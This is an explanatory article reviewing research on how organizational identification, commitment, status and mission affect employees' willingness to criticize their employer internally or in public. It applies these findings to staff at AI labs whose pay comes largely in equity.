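# How Loyalty, Status and Mission Affect Employees' Willingness to Criticize Their Employer, and What Wealth Changes at AI Labs

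## What do identification, status and dissent mean here?

Employees often learn of wrongdoing in their organization before outsiders do, and many say nothing, partly because they fear losing their job or income. Scholars of management and social psychology have also studied employees' ties to their employer. Employees may see the organization as part of themselves, hold high standing in it, or believe in its purpose. Any of these ties can make criticism harder, though they sometimes lead people to speak up.

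Suppose a senior researcher at an AI lab (a company that develops the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind) thinks its leaders are reckless to release a new model before testing is finished. After years of stock grants, she could resign and never need another job. She complains to her manager and argues about the release over lunch, but says nothing in public. Money does not obviously explain her silence. To explain it, we need to know what kind of tie she has to the lab, what forms of speech were open to her, and how close she came to speaking out before she stopped.

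### Identification, and what it is not

Organizational identification is the degree to which a person treats membership of an organization as part of who they are, so that its successes and failures feel like their own. This definition follows Fred Mael and Blake Ashforth, who surveyed 297 alumni of an all-male religious college for *Alumni and their alma mater* (1992). Their six-statement questionnaire is now one of the most common measures of identification with any group. Researchers insert the name of the group they are studying into the statements.

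The more strongly employees agree with a set of six statements about their organization, the stronger their identification with it. One statement is "My organization's successes are my successes," and another is about taking criticism of the organization as a personal insult. *The Effect of Corporate Social Responsibility on Workplace Safety*, a study of employees, used both, with a response scale from 1 to 5. *Examination of the reliability and validity of a French adaptation* used a seven-point scale and included the statement "When I talk about my organization, I usually say 'we' rather than 'they'."

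The remaining statements concern interest in what outsiders think of the group, pleasure when someone praises it, and embarrassment when the media criticize it. In *Psychometric Evaluation of the Identification with the Country Scale*, Landabur, Escobar-Campusano and colleagues (2026) gave all six statements to 523 Chileans, with "my country" in place of the employer. The answers correlated closely enough to treat them as measuring one trait (reliability was 0.87, where 1 is perfect), although one standard test of fit missed its usual cut-off. The statement about taking praise of the group as a personal compliment was most closely related to the trait.

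Four of the six statements, then, are about outsiders' opinions, so a high score already means, in part, that outside criticism of the employer hurts. If a study finds that high scorers dislike criticizing their employer in public, that may be partly because the questionnaire already measures a related attitude.

Identification also varies in depth. In *Identification in Organizations*, Ashforth, Harrison and Corley (2008) distinguish deep identification, where membership has changed how a person sees themselves, from situated identification, a sense of belonging triggered by a cue in the surroundings. Experiments that sort strangers into groups for an afternoon mostly produce the situated kind, which ends with the session. A researcher who has spent six years at a lab probably has something closer to the deep kind. These short experiments can show that belonging changes judgment, but they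 are a poor guide to how much it changes that researcher's judgment.

Identification is easy to confuse with commitment, which is a positive attitude toward an organization that remains separate from the employee. Ashforth and colleagues distinguish the two with questions from the management scholar Michael Pratt. Commitment concerns how happy or satisfied I am with my organization, while identification concerns how I see myself in relation to it. Commitment can also move to a new employer that inspires the same good feeling, but identification is tied to one organization.

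Van Knippenberg and Sleebos (2006), in *Organizational identification versus organizational commitment*, tested the distinction between identification and commitment on 133 university faculty. Among people with equal identification, the more committed were more satisfied with their jobs, felt better supported by the university, and differed in their intention to leave. Among people with equal commitment, those who identified more strongly defined themselves more through their membership. This is one small survey taken at a single moment, and in most samples the two measures correlate strongly. Still, the distinction helps explain how an employee can be fed up with the job, plan to leave, and be furious when a newspaper attacks the employer. Ashforth and colleagues cite staff of the Port Authority, a public agency, who felt anger and frustration when the press attacked its image as a humane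 organization. Job satisfaction would not have predicted that reaction. It is a judgment about the work and its conditions, and researchers measure it with separate questions.

Mission attachment is commitment to the purpose an organization says it serves. An employee who has it knows the purpose, agrees with it, and sees their own work as advancing it. If the researcher came to believe that a rival lab was more likely to make AI safe, her attachment to that mission would give her a reason to move, while her identification with her present lab would give her a reason to stay. *Organizational Mission as a Core Dimension in Employee Retention* reports on a questionnaire sent to 991 employees of a YMCA, a nonprofit that runs youth and recreation services. Staff who felt warmly about the mission were more satisfied and more inclined to stay, but unhappiness with pay tended to override the mission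 as a reason for staying, above all among full-time workers. At an AI lab, by contrast, pay and mission are usually both reasons to stay, so it is hard to tell from outside which of them is keeping someone there.

Rank is a person's position in the hierarchy, and it usually brings both power (control over resources) and status (respect from others). Elite status is broader because it can come from rank, from belonging to a prestigious organization, or from access to its inner circle. A young engineer at a famous lab may have considerable elite status without managing anyone.

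### What counts as dissent

The management scholar Jill Graham introduced the concept of principled dissent in a 1986 essay. It is an effort, inside or outside the organization, to protest or change a practice one finds morally objectionable. Its motive distinguishes it from other dissent. *Organizational Dissent*, a university textbook from FHSU Pressbooks, contrasts it with dissent for personal advantage, such as complaints about bad shifts or low pay. The researcher has an ordinary workplace grievance if she protests that her own team has too little computing power, but her dissent is principled if she protests that the safety team has too little to keep the lab's promises. Real complaints often combine personal and moral motives.

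She has several ways to object, and they differ in who hears her and whether she puts her name to it.

| What she does | Who hears it | Do outsiders learn who she is? | Public dissent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects to colleagues, managers or an internal channel | People in the lab | No | No |
| Reports confidentially to a regulator | Officials | Only the officials | No |
| Makes an anonymous remark to a reporter | The reporter, then readers | Only the reporter | No, because she does not speak openly |
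| Publishes signed criticism of the lab | Anyone | Yes | Yes |
| Resigns and explains why in public | Anyone | Yes | Yes, if the explanation faults the lab |

Whistleblowing can take more than one of these forms. In *Organizational Dissidence*, Near and Miceli (1985) define it as a current or former member's disclosure of an organization's illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices to people or organizations that may be able to act on them. Some scholars count only complaints made outside the organization. Near and Miceli also include internal ones, partly because nobody had yet shown that the two work differently. They exclude suggestions for improving legitimate practices, and they add that whistleblowers lack the authority to stop the practice themselves.

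That exclusion matters at AI labs, where a contested decision may be legal. A researcher who objects to an early release might consider it illegitimate, or might just think it is a bad business judgment. For Near and Miceli, whether an act is illegitimate depends on the observer's view. Two colleagues could therefore send the same memo about the same release, and only the one who considered the release illegitimate would be blowing the whistle.

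Outsiders normally don't see internal objections or confidential reports, so when a lab's staff never criticize it in the press, they may be content or they may be arguing internally. The researcher in the example is silent in public but not with her manager. Resignations are also ambiguous, because someone who leaves without explanation may be protesting or may just want a rest.

A warning about a technology is also different from criticism of an employer. "Advanced AI could escape human control" is a claim about the technology, and heads of AI labs have said much the same. An employee who repeats it in public may agree completely with the boss. "My lab released this model before it finished the tests" accuses particular people of acting wrongly, and only this kind of statement is public dissent. "All the labs are moving too fast" falls between the two, because it criticizes the speaker's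 employer without saying that her colleagues have behaved worse than people at other labs.

### From seeing a practice to speaking about it

Near and Miceli say an observer decides whether a practice is wrong and whether to report it. People are more likely to judge it wrong when the evidence is unambiguous and the practice conflicts with their own values or the organization's professed values. The decision to report depends on whether the wrong is serious, whether the observer knows where to report it, whether reporting would work and nothing else would, and whether she has the money, emotional support and temperament to bear the consequences. Work on principled dissent adds a sense of personal responsibility, which the business news site SmartBrief lists alongside the seriousness of the issue and the feasibility of a response. Combining these accounts, with noticing the practice and choosing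 an audience as separate steps, gives a six-step sequence.

| Step | What could act on the researcher at this point |
|---|---|
| Noticing the practice | Status: access to the inner circle shows her more, though often through its members' eyes |
| Judging it wrong | Identification: a fault in the lab feels like a fault in her. Mission: a good end may excuse the release, or supply the standard it breaks. Money: unsold shares give her a reason to think well of the lab |
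| Feeling responsible | Identification: "we" did this, so "we" should fix it. Status: seniority makes it her business |
| Expecting speech to help | Status: leaders may listen to her in private. Mission: she may doubt that criticism would make AI any safer |
| Choosing an audience | Identification: going outside feels like betrayal. Mission: public criticism might help a less careful rival |
| Accepting the cost | Fear: dismissal, legal trouble, lost friends. Money: pay she would forfeit, or savings that let her forfeit it. Status: standing she would not get back |

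For lab staff, these are conjectures. Keeping the steps separate matters because the same influence can work in opposite directions at different steps. Jessica Kennedy analysed a survey of more than 11,000 US federal employees for the dissertation *Power and Dissent*. Higher-ranking employees had lower odds of perceiving and reporting unethical activity, but among employees who perceived it, those of higher rank had higher odds of dissenting.

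The point at which a person stops short of dissent also matters. An employee who never judges the practice wrong does not feel silenced, because she sees nothing to report. Neither legal protection nor a fortune would change her behaviour, but both can help someone who has already decided that the lab is in the wrong and is weighing the risks of saying so.

Even people who have got that far may be held back more by doubt that speaking up will work than by fear of what they could lose. Near and Miceli cite a 1981 survey by the US Merit Systems Protection Board, a federal agency, which drew answers from about 65% of a random sample of 12,000 government employees. About 80% of respondents put effectiveness among the top two things that would encourage them to report wrongdoing, while about 40% put protection from retaliation there. People may prefer to give the nobler-sounding reason, and civil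 servants are harder to fire than most workers. But in later studies by Near, Miceli and colleagues, whistleblowers' willingness to complain again was related to whether they thought managers' attitudes had changed, and not to whether they had suffered retaliation. Financial freedom doesn't give a researcher a reason to speak up if she expects the lab to release the model whatever she says.

### How labs pay in equity

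The form of her pay determines what she would give up at the last step. AI labs pay staff partly in equity, meaning shares or rights to shares in the company. An option is a right to buy shares at a fixed price. Restricted stock is shares that become the employee's over time or when other conditions are met. Vested equity already belongs to her, but she loses any unvested equity if she leaves.

Vested shares in a private company are not cash, because employees cannot sell them on a stock exchange. According to 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026), the main way for staff to cash out before a listing is a tender offer, a sale that the company organizes. Outside investors or the company buy the employees' shares, and former employees could also take part in OpenAI's 2026 sale. Wilson's *AI liquidity* (2026) reported in June that OpenAI and Anthropic staff had cashed out US$14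 billion.

The company decides which employees may sell their shares. For its October 2025 sale, OpenAI required staff to have held their shares for two years, according to 36氪's *还没IPO，OpenAI 600名员工已套现66亿美元* (2026). A stock market listing would loosen that control. On October 26, Anthropic filed a registration to sell shares to the public (*Form S-1*, 2026).

Two equally wealthy researchers can face different financial risks when they criticize their lab. One has sold most of her shares, and nothing she says about the lab can reduce the money she has in the bank. The other still holds her shares, so if she publicly accuses the lab and its value falls, she loses money, as does every colleague who owns shares.

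## Does identifying with an employer make people excuse its wrongdoing?

A researcher who has sold her shares may still keep quiet about her lab. She may see nothing wrong with what it did, or she may think it was wrong but feel that telling outsiders would be a betrayal. There is decent experimental evidence that loyalty makes people less willing to report someone close to them. The evidence that identifying with an employer makes its conduct look better is more indirect, and studies disagree about whether attached employees are less likely to take a complaint outside the company.

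### Excusing a wrong, or seeing it and staying loyal

A researcher who identifies with her lab will take an accusation against it personally. She could relieve the discomfort by objecting or leaving. But it is much easier to excuse the lab by deciding, for example, that the tests it skipped were a formality or that its rivals are worse, and she then sees no reason to object.

Theoretical work suggests how identifying with an employer might lead people to excuse its wrongdoing. Dukerich, Kramer and McLean Parks wrote about the dangers of identification in a 1998 book chapter, "The dark side of organizational identification". Conroy, Henle and colleagues (2017), in *Where there is light, there is dark*, credit them with the idea of over-identification, in which a person's needs come to depend almost entirely on belonging to the organization. Such an employee has little independent basis for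 judging it. WashU's *Deep psychological contracts formed between employees and employers*, an article about McLean Parks's work, connects intense identification with a role to "crimes of obedience", wrongs that people commit because the organization expects them to. Umphress and Bingham (2011), in *When Employees Do Bad Things for Good Reasons*, borrowed the term "neutralization" for the process of excusing an act, in which people lose sight of what is wrong with it and it stops troubling them.

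Even if the researcher doesn't excuse the practice, loyalty could keep her from telling anyone about it. *The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff* (Waytz, Dungan and Young, 2013) describes whistleblowing as a trade-off between fairness, which demands the same treatment for everyone, and loyalty, which demands that people favour their own group. An employee who reports a colleague's fraud serves fairness but looks disloyal. If she keeps quiet, she puts loyalty first, even though she still knows it was fraud.

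### Experiments on fairness and loyalty

Waytz and colleagues ran five studies with people who do small paid tasks on Amazon's Mechanical Turk website. In the first, 83 people answered questions about how much they valued fairness over loyalty. They also rated how likely they would be to report seven offences, from taking $1 out of a restaurant's tip jar to fatally stabbing a shopkeeper, if the offender were a stranger, an acquaintance, a close friend or a family member. People who put fairness ahead of loyalty were more willing to report. The correlation was 0.28 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one), so the preference accounted for about 8% of the differences in people's willingness to report.

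To test whether loyalty causes silence or is only correlated with it, the researchers next tried to change people's priorities. They had 142 new participants write short essays arguing either that being just matters more than being loyal or the reverse, and then rate their willingness to report the same offences on a scale from 1 to 7. Ratings averaged 4.98 after the fairness essays and 4.47 after the loyalty essays, a gap of 0.47 standard deviations, which is usually called a small-to-medium effect. Participants might have guessed what the researchers wanted, so they presented the essays and the offences as two separate studies in a repeat with 151 people. The gap shrank to 0.36 standard deviations.

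The essays mattered most when the offender was close to the participant.

| Offender | First experiment: fairness essay | First experiment: loyalty essay | Repeat: fairness essay | Repeat: loyalty essay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family member | 4.44 | 3.56 | 4.04 | 3.45 |
| Close friend | 4.65 | 3.96 | 4.34 | 3.84 |
| Acquaintance | 5.33 | 4.99 | 5.03 | 4.74 |
| Stranger | 5.48 | 5.37 | 5.29 | 5.17 |

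For strangers, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. This pattern makes sense if the essays affected loyalty, since people owe little loyalty to a stranger. If the essays had only put people in a stern or forgiving mood, the difference should have appeared for strangers too. However, the researchers had not predicted the pattern, and it was only borderline significant in the repeat study.

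Another 135 people recalled a real occasion when someone they knew had done wrong. Half described a time they had reported the person, and the rest a time they had not. Those who had reported rated fairness as a stronger influence on their decision than loyalty (7.98 against 4.72 out of 10). Those who had kept quiet rated loyalty higher (7.55, against 4.51 for fairness). But loyalty is a flattering reason to give for doing nothing, and some of them may have kept quiet out of fear or laziness.

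The last study came closest to real behaviour. Its 157 participants wrote about the importance of either fairness or loyalty among Mechanical Turk workers, then typed out the numbers from 1 to 30 in words. Next they saw what they believed was the previous worker's careless attempt at the same task. They said whether the website's researchers should block that worker from future studies, and whether the worker had broken any rules. Waytz and colleagues averaged the two answers and called the result whistleblowing. The average score was 4.36 for participants who had written about fairness and 3.72 for those who had written about loyalty, a gap of 0.37 standard deviations.

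That average combines a question about reporting (whether to block the worker) with one about judgment (whether the worker broke any rules), so it can't separate staying loyal from excusing wrongdoing. The people who wrote about loyalty may have shielded someone they thought was guilty, or they may have thought the work wasn't so bad. No group wrote a neutral essay, so the experiments also can't show whether thinking about loyalty made people less willing to speak up or thinking about fairness made them more willing.

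### Federal employees who had seen wrongdoing

*The power of moral concerns in predicting whistleblowing decisions* (Dungan, Young and Waytz, 2019) examined the idea in real workplaces, using a 2010 US Merit Systems Protection Board survey answered by 42,020 federal employees. Of these, 3,770 said they had personally seen illegal or wasteful activity in their agency during the past year. Among these witnesses, 1,764 had reported it to someone with authority to act, and 1,312 had told nobody. The researchers left out most of the rest, who had told only family, friends, co-workers or some unnamed "other".

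They then tested 14 factors at once, including fear of reprisal, job satisfaction and the fairness of the agency. The loyalty factor combined five worries about reporting: that it might get someone in trouble, harm the agency's reputation, cause other things to be investigated, damage relations with co-workers, or make the employee look disloyal. Loyalty was the strongest predictor of how likely witnesses said they would be to report various wrongdoers in future (a standardized coefficient of −0.19, where 0 means no relation). Witnesses with more of these worries said they were less likely to report. The second strongest predictor was concern for people outside the agency, which was associated with being more likely to report.

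Loyalty mattered less to whether witnesses had actually reported wrongdoing. Each extra point on the four-point loyalty scale went with about 12% lower odds of reporting. About 57% of the witnesses in this analysis had reported, so one more point of loyalty would lower that rate to about 54%, while one more point of concern for others would raise it to about 64%. The loyalty result was only borderline significant once the researchers accounted for how often the wrongdoing happened and how much it cost. Fear of reprisal did not predict actual reporting, although witnesses who attached more importance to anonymity and protection were less likely to have reported.

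The meaning of the loyalty factor is debatable. Someone who scores high on it may love the agency or may fear being isolated at work. One statement that sounds like loyalty, "I am prepared to make enormous sacrifices for the good of the agency", grouped statistically with concern for others, the factor associated with more reporting. Dungan and colleagues noticed the ambiguity and kept the statement in that factor.

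Employees who had stayed silent might also have chosen loyalty afterwards as an excuse. To reduce this risk, the researchers asked 150 American workers one question about each factor before mentioning whistleblowing. Loyalty was again the strongest predictor, with a coefficient of −0.41, though this time only of what people said they would do. When the same workers guessed what would drive a colleague's decision, they ranked loyalty eleventh of the 14 factors and put protection from reprisal and fear of it near the top. If managers and lawmakers guess the same way, they will design whistleblowing rules to address fear and not loyalty.

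We cannot tell from the federal results whether anyone excused the agency. Nine in ten respondents said they had witnessed nothing illegal or wasteful. Some had surely seen practices that a less devoted colleague would have called wasteful, and answered "no" in good faith. The main analysis of reporting excluded everyone who answered "no," so it covers only people who had already decided that something was wrong. It is therefore evidence about the trade-off, and it may understate the total effect of loyalty if the most loyal employees didn't think they had witnessed any wrongdoing. Researchers could test for this the way Kennedy did for rank, because witnesses and non-witnesses both answered the loyalty questions.

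### Doing wrong for the employer's benefit

Research on unethical pro-organizational behavior, meaning unethical acts that employees commit to help their organization, bears more directly on whether they excuse wrongdoing. Examples include lying to placate a customer, selling an unsafe product and shredding documents. Doing these things is different from keeping quiet while others do them. But an employee who misleads customers for the company's sake has probably found an excuse for it, and the same excuse would apply when a colleague does it.

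Umphress, Bingham and Mitchell (2010), in *Unethical Behavior in the Name of the Company*, predicted that employees who identified strongly with their employer would be more willing to act unethically on its behalf. In two field studies, they found that identification was linked to unethical acts only when employees also held strong reciprocity beliefs, meaning that they thought good treatment by the company should be returned. The researchers were surprised that identification alone was not enough, according to BYU Marriott's *Why Employees Do Bad Things for Companies They Love*. On this account, a researcher who feels that the lab is part of her is more likely than others to hide a bad test result only if she also feels she owes the lab for hiring her young, paying her well and giving her interesting problems.

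Later studies found a weak link even without reciprocity. *Do gender, age and tenure matter when behaving unethically for organizations* (Dadaboyev, Paek and Choi, 2023) combined 31 samples with 8,861 participants. The average correlation between identification and unethical acts for the employer was 0.19 (margin of error about 0.13 to 0.25), after correction for imprecise questionnaires. Identification therefore accounts for less than 4% of the variation between people in such acts. The link was stronger among men but did not vary with age or years in the job. A link this weak is easy to miss in a single study, which may be why Umphress and colleagues did not find one without reciprocity.

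Even this weak correlation may overstate the effect of loyalty. *The Role of Self-Interest in Unethical Pro-Organizational Behavior* (Steele, Rees and Berry, 2024) uses existing research to test whether people break rules out of devotion to their employer or out of self-interest. If devotion is the reason, rule-breaking should go with attachment and good relations at work, whereas if self-interest is the reason, it should go with selfish traits and motives. Seven of the eight self-interest predictions held up, compared with two of the eight devotion predictions. Correlations with rule-breaking averaged 0.33 for the self-interest measures and 0.09 for the devotion measures.

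This is the best evidence available on the question, and it casts some doubt on the idea that employees do wrong out of loyalty. An employee who hides a product defect helps the company, but she also protects her bonus and her standing with her boss. Loyalty and self-interest are even harder to separate at a firm that pays in shares. Identifying with an employer probably makes people slightly more likely to overlook its faults, but some of what looks like loyalty is self-interest.

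### Do attached employees avoid going outside?

If attachment makes people excuse their employer or put loyalty first, the most attached employees should be the least willing to take a complaint to outsiders. Some studies find this, but several do not.

Sims and Keenan (1998), in *Predictors of external whistleblowing*, found that commitment to the organization, job satisfaction and years of service had no significant effect on decisions to report wrongdoing outside the organization. Supervisors' support, informal policies, gender and the employee's ideals did affect those decisions. Odri, Volarov and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Whistleblowing Intention*, surveyed 220 employees in Serbia. More committed employees were more willing to report inside the organization, but commitment had no clear relation to reporting outside it. Employees who most feared retaliation were more willing to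 report outside, perhaps because they did not trust their own managers with a complaint.

In *Whistleblowing in the travel industry*, Güven and Şahin (2024) surveyed 430 Turkish travel agency staff and found that emotional commitment to their employer was related to their attitudes toward external whistleblowing. Those attitudes were unfavourable overall. The questionnaire included a statement about sharing the wrongdoing on social networks, so the study is one of the few in this literature to touch on public dissent. Güven and Şahin also cite two earlier studies in which commitment made people less inclined to report wrongdoing outside the organization, and two in which it had no effect.

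The relation between commitment and reporting wrongdoing may also be curved. In a national sample of management accountants, Somers and Casal (1994), in *Organizational Commitment and Whistle-Blowing*, found that those with moderate commitment were the most likely to say they would report it. Perhaps the least committed didn't care enough to report it, and the most committed cared too much about the firm. Researchers who test such data only for a linear relation can easily conclude that there is none. According to Odri and colleagues, however, the curve applied to internal reports, and commitment did not predict external ones.

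The federal survey also produced a null result. Among witnesses who had reported something, the loyalty factor did not predict whether they had used internal or external channels. But only 359 had gone outside, and 272 of those had also reported internally. The external group also combines the news media with the police, union representatives, members of Congress and government watchdogs, so the result provides almost no evidence about criticism in the press.

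These null results make it unlikely that attached employees have a strong, general tendency to avoid outsiders, but they don't rule out a weaker one. A survey of 220 people would miss a true correlation of 0.1 more often than it would detect it.

### Why the results disagree

Most of these researchers asked people what they would do, but people report wrongdoing less often than they say they would. Dungan and colleagues cite an experiment in which only 9.4% of participants blew the whistle when they had the chance. In *Whistleblowing in Organizations*, Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran (2005) pooled 193 correlations from 26 samples with 18,781 people. Features of the person, the setting and the wrongdoing were all more strongly related to the intention to report than to actual reporting. In the federal survey, loyalty was likewise the strongest of the 14 factors for intentions but only the fifth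 strongest for whether witnesses had actually reported.

Factors do not always have less influence on real decisions than on hypothetical ones. In *Intention without action?*, Oelrich (2021) surveyed 1,416 employees in China, Germany and Russia and compared both kinds of decision within a single study. The same factors mattered in both, but retaliation and companies' compliance measures had more influence on real decisions. Oelrich also points out that the 2005 analysis mixed studies of different designs and lacked data on several factors for one kind of decision or the other. Oelrich did not examine loyalty, so the best guide to how much of its effect carries over to real decisions remains the federal survey, in which a modest part did.

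Another source of disagreement is that most of the studies of external reporting measured commitment rather than identification. The scale in the Serbian survey combines a feeling of belonging to the organization, which is close to identification, with a sense that it would be wrong to leave, which is closer to duty. If belonging makes employees excuse wrongdoing and duty makes them want to correct it, the two effects could cancel out in the combined score. Nobody has shown that this happens, but the university survey by van Knippenberg and Sleebos makes it plausible.

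Surveys taken at a single point in time also make it hard to separate cause from effect. An employee who reported a fraud and lost a promotion for it will probably feel less committed when she later fills out the survey. Her answers would make it look as though low commitment leads to whistleblowing, even though she reported the fraud before her commitment fell. Odri and colleagues acknowledge that causation in their data might run in the opposite direction, or that an unmeasured factor might explain the relationship.

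Probably the most important difference is who did the wrong and who suffered from it. In the experiments by Waytz and colleagues, the offender is always an individual. One of the seven offences is embezzling $1,000 from a workplace, where the employer is the victim and a loyal employee has good reason to report it. Much the same is true of the federal survey, where 60% of the wrongdoing was waste. A witness's loyalty to a colleague could conflict with loyalty to the agency. When a wrong hurts the group, reporting it can be an act of loyalty. This may explain why reminding people of loyalty to their group made them more willing to report unethical behaviour in an experiment by Hildreth, Gino and Bazerman, which Dungan and colleagues also cite.

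Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran were surprised to find that people were more willing to report wrongdoers who were close to them. *Psychological and Hierarchical Closeness as Opposing Factors in Whistleblowing* (Batolas, Perkovic and Mitkidis, 2022) combined 22 experiments with 4,316 participants and found that two kinds of closeness had opposite effects. Emotional closeness to the offender lowered the intention to report by 0.46 standard deviations, while closeness in the hierarchy raised it by 0.34, because people were more willing to report an equal than a boss. The two effects often cancel out because colleagues of equal rank are also the most likely to become friends.

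Batolas and colleagues deliberately excluded studies of the tie between the whistleblower and the organization. Their results, like those of the essay experiments, are therefore about protecting individuals, whereas releasing a model too early is the act of a lab. For an engineer there, objecting might still mean accusing a person, either a chief executive she has barely met or the friend at the next desk who signed off the tests. The experiments suggest that loyalty would hold her back more from accusing the friend, while rank would hold her back more from accusing the chief executive.

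## Why do committed employees object inside but not in public?

People who identify with a group are often more willing than others to criticize it, provided they think it is harming itself. It is much less certain that they will do so in front of outsiders. For example, an engineer who is committed to her lab may argue against a release at every team meeting, even if she can't bring herself to accuse a friend, while a colleague who cares less about the lab may look for another job.

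### Loyalty as a reason to complain

In his classic *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that members of a declining organization can leave ("exit") or complain ("voice"). Loyalty makes them reluctant to leave, and people who plan to stay have more reason to try to fix things. Hirschman also expected loyal members' complaints to be more effective, as Jung and Choi note in *Voices of Loyal Members* (2025). But he counted protests to the public as voice too, so his theory doesn't predict whether a loyal researcher would write to her manager or to a newspaper.

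The psychologist Dominic Packer set out a more exact theory, the normative conflict model, in *On Being Both With Us and Against Us* (2008). A norm here is whatever most members of a group do or think. The model predicts that a member will try to change a norm when she both identifies strongly with the group and sees a conflict between the norm and some better standard, usually because she thinks the norm harms the group. A member who identifies strongly but sees no conflict will follow the norm. One who sees a conflict but doesn't identify with the group is more likely to distance herself from the group than to try to fix it.

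According to *Loyal rebels?* (Dahling and Gutworth, 2017), the better standard can come from a person's own morals, another group's practices or a professional code. A researcher at an AI lab might compare an early release with the lab's published promises or with a rival's longer tests.

A later version of the model, by Packer and Miners, adds the costs and benefits of acting. As Bükün (2021) explains in *The Role of Emotions and Group Identification in Decision to Dissent*, each combination of identification and conflict then has two possible outcomes. Applied to the early release, they look like this:

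| | Sees a conflict with a better standard | Sees no conflict |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong identifier** | Objects in order to change the practice, or goes along uneasily if objecting seems too costly | Supports the release, or argues against it anyway if she thinks a contrary view would help the lab |
| **Weak identifier** | Withdraws from the lab, or objects for his own purposes if leaving would cost him a lot | Takes no interest, or goes along because staying pays |

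The term "uneasy conformity" fits an employee who loves the organization, thinks it is making a mistake and says nothing. But this category makes the model hard to refute, because the model can then explain both speech and silence. When a devoted employee stays quiet, we can always say that the drawbacks of speaking must have seemed too great. Researchers can only test the model properly if they hold those drawbacks constant or measure them in advance.

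### Harm to the group and harm to individuals

*Loyal Deviance* (Packer and Chasteen, 2010) tested the model in four studies. In the first, people recalled disagreements within their groups, and those who identified strongly with their group said they had disagreed for its sake. That explanation flatters the person giving it, so the two experiments that followed are better evidence.

Packer's *The interactive influence of conscientiousness and openness to experience on dissent* (2010) reports combined figures for one of these experiments and an unpublished one of the same design. The 145 participants, all University of Toronto students, read that 84% of their fellow students held fairly positive attitudes toward plagiarism or, in the other version, favoured limits on free speech on campus. Some had to think of ways this attitude could harm the student body as a whole, and others of ways it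 could harm individual students. They then rated from 1 to 6 how willing they were to express disagreement in seven ways, such as giving a speech or writing to a student newspaper.

Among students who had thought about harm to the group, each extra point of identification on a six-point scale went with 0.31 points more willingness to dissent. Among those who had thought about harm to individuals, the figure was −0.15, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Strong identifiers were more willing to dissent than weak identifiers only when they had the group's interests in mind, so they were not just more outspoken people.

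This gives less reason to hope that loyal staff will protect the public. If a researcher thinks an early release could injure users but would not damage the lab itself, the model gives no reason to expect her identification with the lab to make her speak. Even the "individuals" in the experiment were fellow students, and nobody asked about harm to outsiders, the people a reckless release would mostly endanger.

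The students in the experiment were also told to think of harms. Without that prompt, devoted members may never think of them. Bükün surveyed 362 employees and 282 students of a Turkish university about practices that might harm it. People who thought a practice threatened the university's image were more likely to see a conflict with a better standard, but this link was not significantly stronger among people who identified strongly with the university. In that sample, devotion did not make people quicker to recognize a harmful practice.

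It is easy to tick a box saying that you would write to a newspaper, so in their last study Packer and Chasteen recorded the opinions that students expressed in what they believed was an online chat. They found the same pattern. Packer describes a similar session with 33 students at Ohio State University. The software showed them enthusiastic posts about campus drinking, supposedly by three other students, and asked them to reply to one. About a third disagreed. The chat was fairly anonymous, which probably made disagreeing easier than it would be face to face in a meeting.

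Dahling and Gutworth tested the model in workplaces, where people can lose their jobs. They studied constructive deviance, which means breaking a rule to help the organization or the people it serves, as when a waiter accepts an expired gift certificate to keep a valuable customer. Among students with jobs, those who identified more with their employer reported more of this rule-breaking only when they saw a conflict between the employer's rules and a better standard. In a sample of working adults, the link appeared only among those who felt uncomfortable about such a conflict.

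The result may help explain why earlier studies of identification and constructive deviance found positive, negative and null relationships, although it concerns breaking a rule for a customer rather than criticizing a boss. If a survey combines employees who object to company practice with employees who are happy with it, identification could increase deviance in one group and reduce it in the other, and the average effect could be near zero.

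All this evidence concerns dissent addressed mainly to other members of the group. The students in the chat thought they were addressing fellow students, and a student newspaper is mostly for students. Dahling and Gutworth also describe a study in which committed Republicans who felt a conflict with their party's norms were more willing to support the Affordable Care Act, but the audience was other Republicans. These studies support the idea that loyalty encourages internal dissent, but they provide almost no evidence about public dissent.

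### Surveys of internal reporting

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2018) surveyed 667 employees of Chinese organizations in two waves for *Psychological mechanisms linking ethical climate to employee whistle-blowing intention*. Employees who thought their organization had a more ethical climate were more willing to report wrongdoing internally, and identification with the organization helped to explain why. Identification had a weaker effect among people who disliked taking risks. It may give employees a reason to report wrongdoing without removing their fear of doing so.

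The link is stronger in *Organizational Identification, Corporate Ethical Values, and Intention to Report Peers' Unethical Behavior* (Aleassa and Zurigat, 2014), a survey of 244 nurses in Jordan. The nurses read about a colleague's unethical behaviour and said how likely they would be to report it. Identification with the hospital accounted for 19.4% of the variation in their answers, a lot for a study of this kind. However, Aleassa and Zurigat tested identification without controlling for anything else. Nurses who thought their hospital had high ethical standards were also more willing to report, and they may have identified with it more because of those standards.

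For the nurses, loyalty to a colleague could conflict with loyalty to the hospital. Taylor and Curtis (2007), in *Whistleblowing in Audit Firms*, measured which loyalty auditors at an international accounting firm put first, and gave them three stories about a superior's misconduct, such as signing off on a check that nobody had completed. Auditors who put the firm ahead of their colleagues were not significantly more likely to report the misconduct, but they were more willing to persist with a report and to support others who reported.

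What loyalty requires is harder to see when the organization's leaders have approved the practice. How clear the wrong is also matters. Strategic Finance, a magazine for accountants, describes two experiments by Liu and Xu in which some participants shared a social identity with the wrongdoer and others did not. Accounting students who shared the identity were more likely to report the person for inflating a company's earnings by arbitrarily changing its accounting estimates. Sharing an identity made no difference when the person inflated earnings by producing more goods than necessary, which is easier to defend.

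In the second experiment, experienced workers considered a case in which someone had failed to report a data breach to senior management. If hackers could get at customers' information, people who shared an identity with the offender were again more likely to report. If the information had stayed secure, this tendency weakened or reversed. An AI release that skips some tests but causes no visible damage looks more like the secure case. A loyal employee might therefore report a colleague for faking test results but excuse a decision to stop testing early.

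Jung and Choi examined what happens to people after they speak up. They analysed answers from 442 cadets at a South Korean military academy that officially encourages suggestions and criticism. The cadets rated their identification with the academy using Mael and Ashforth's six statements. About two weeks later, a randomly chosen peer rated how often each cadet made recommendations or voiced unpopular opinions, and supervisors rated the cadet's performance.

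Cadets who identified more strongly spoke up more (a standardized coefficient of 0.28). This held after Jung and Choi controlled for how well the cadets got on with their commander and how supported they felt, neither of which predicted speaking up. Cadets who spoke up more also received better performance ratings, but only if they identified strongly (0.26, compared with a negligible −0.06 for weak identifiers).

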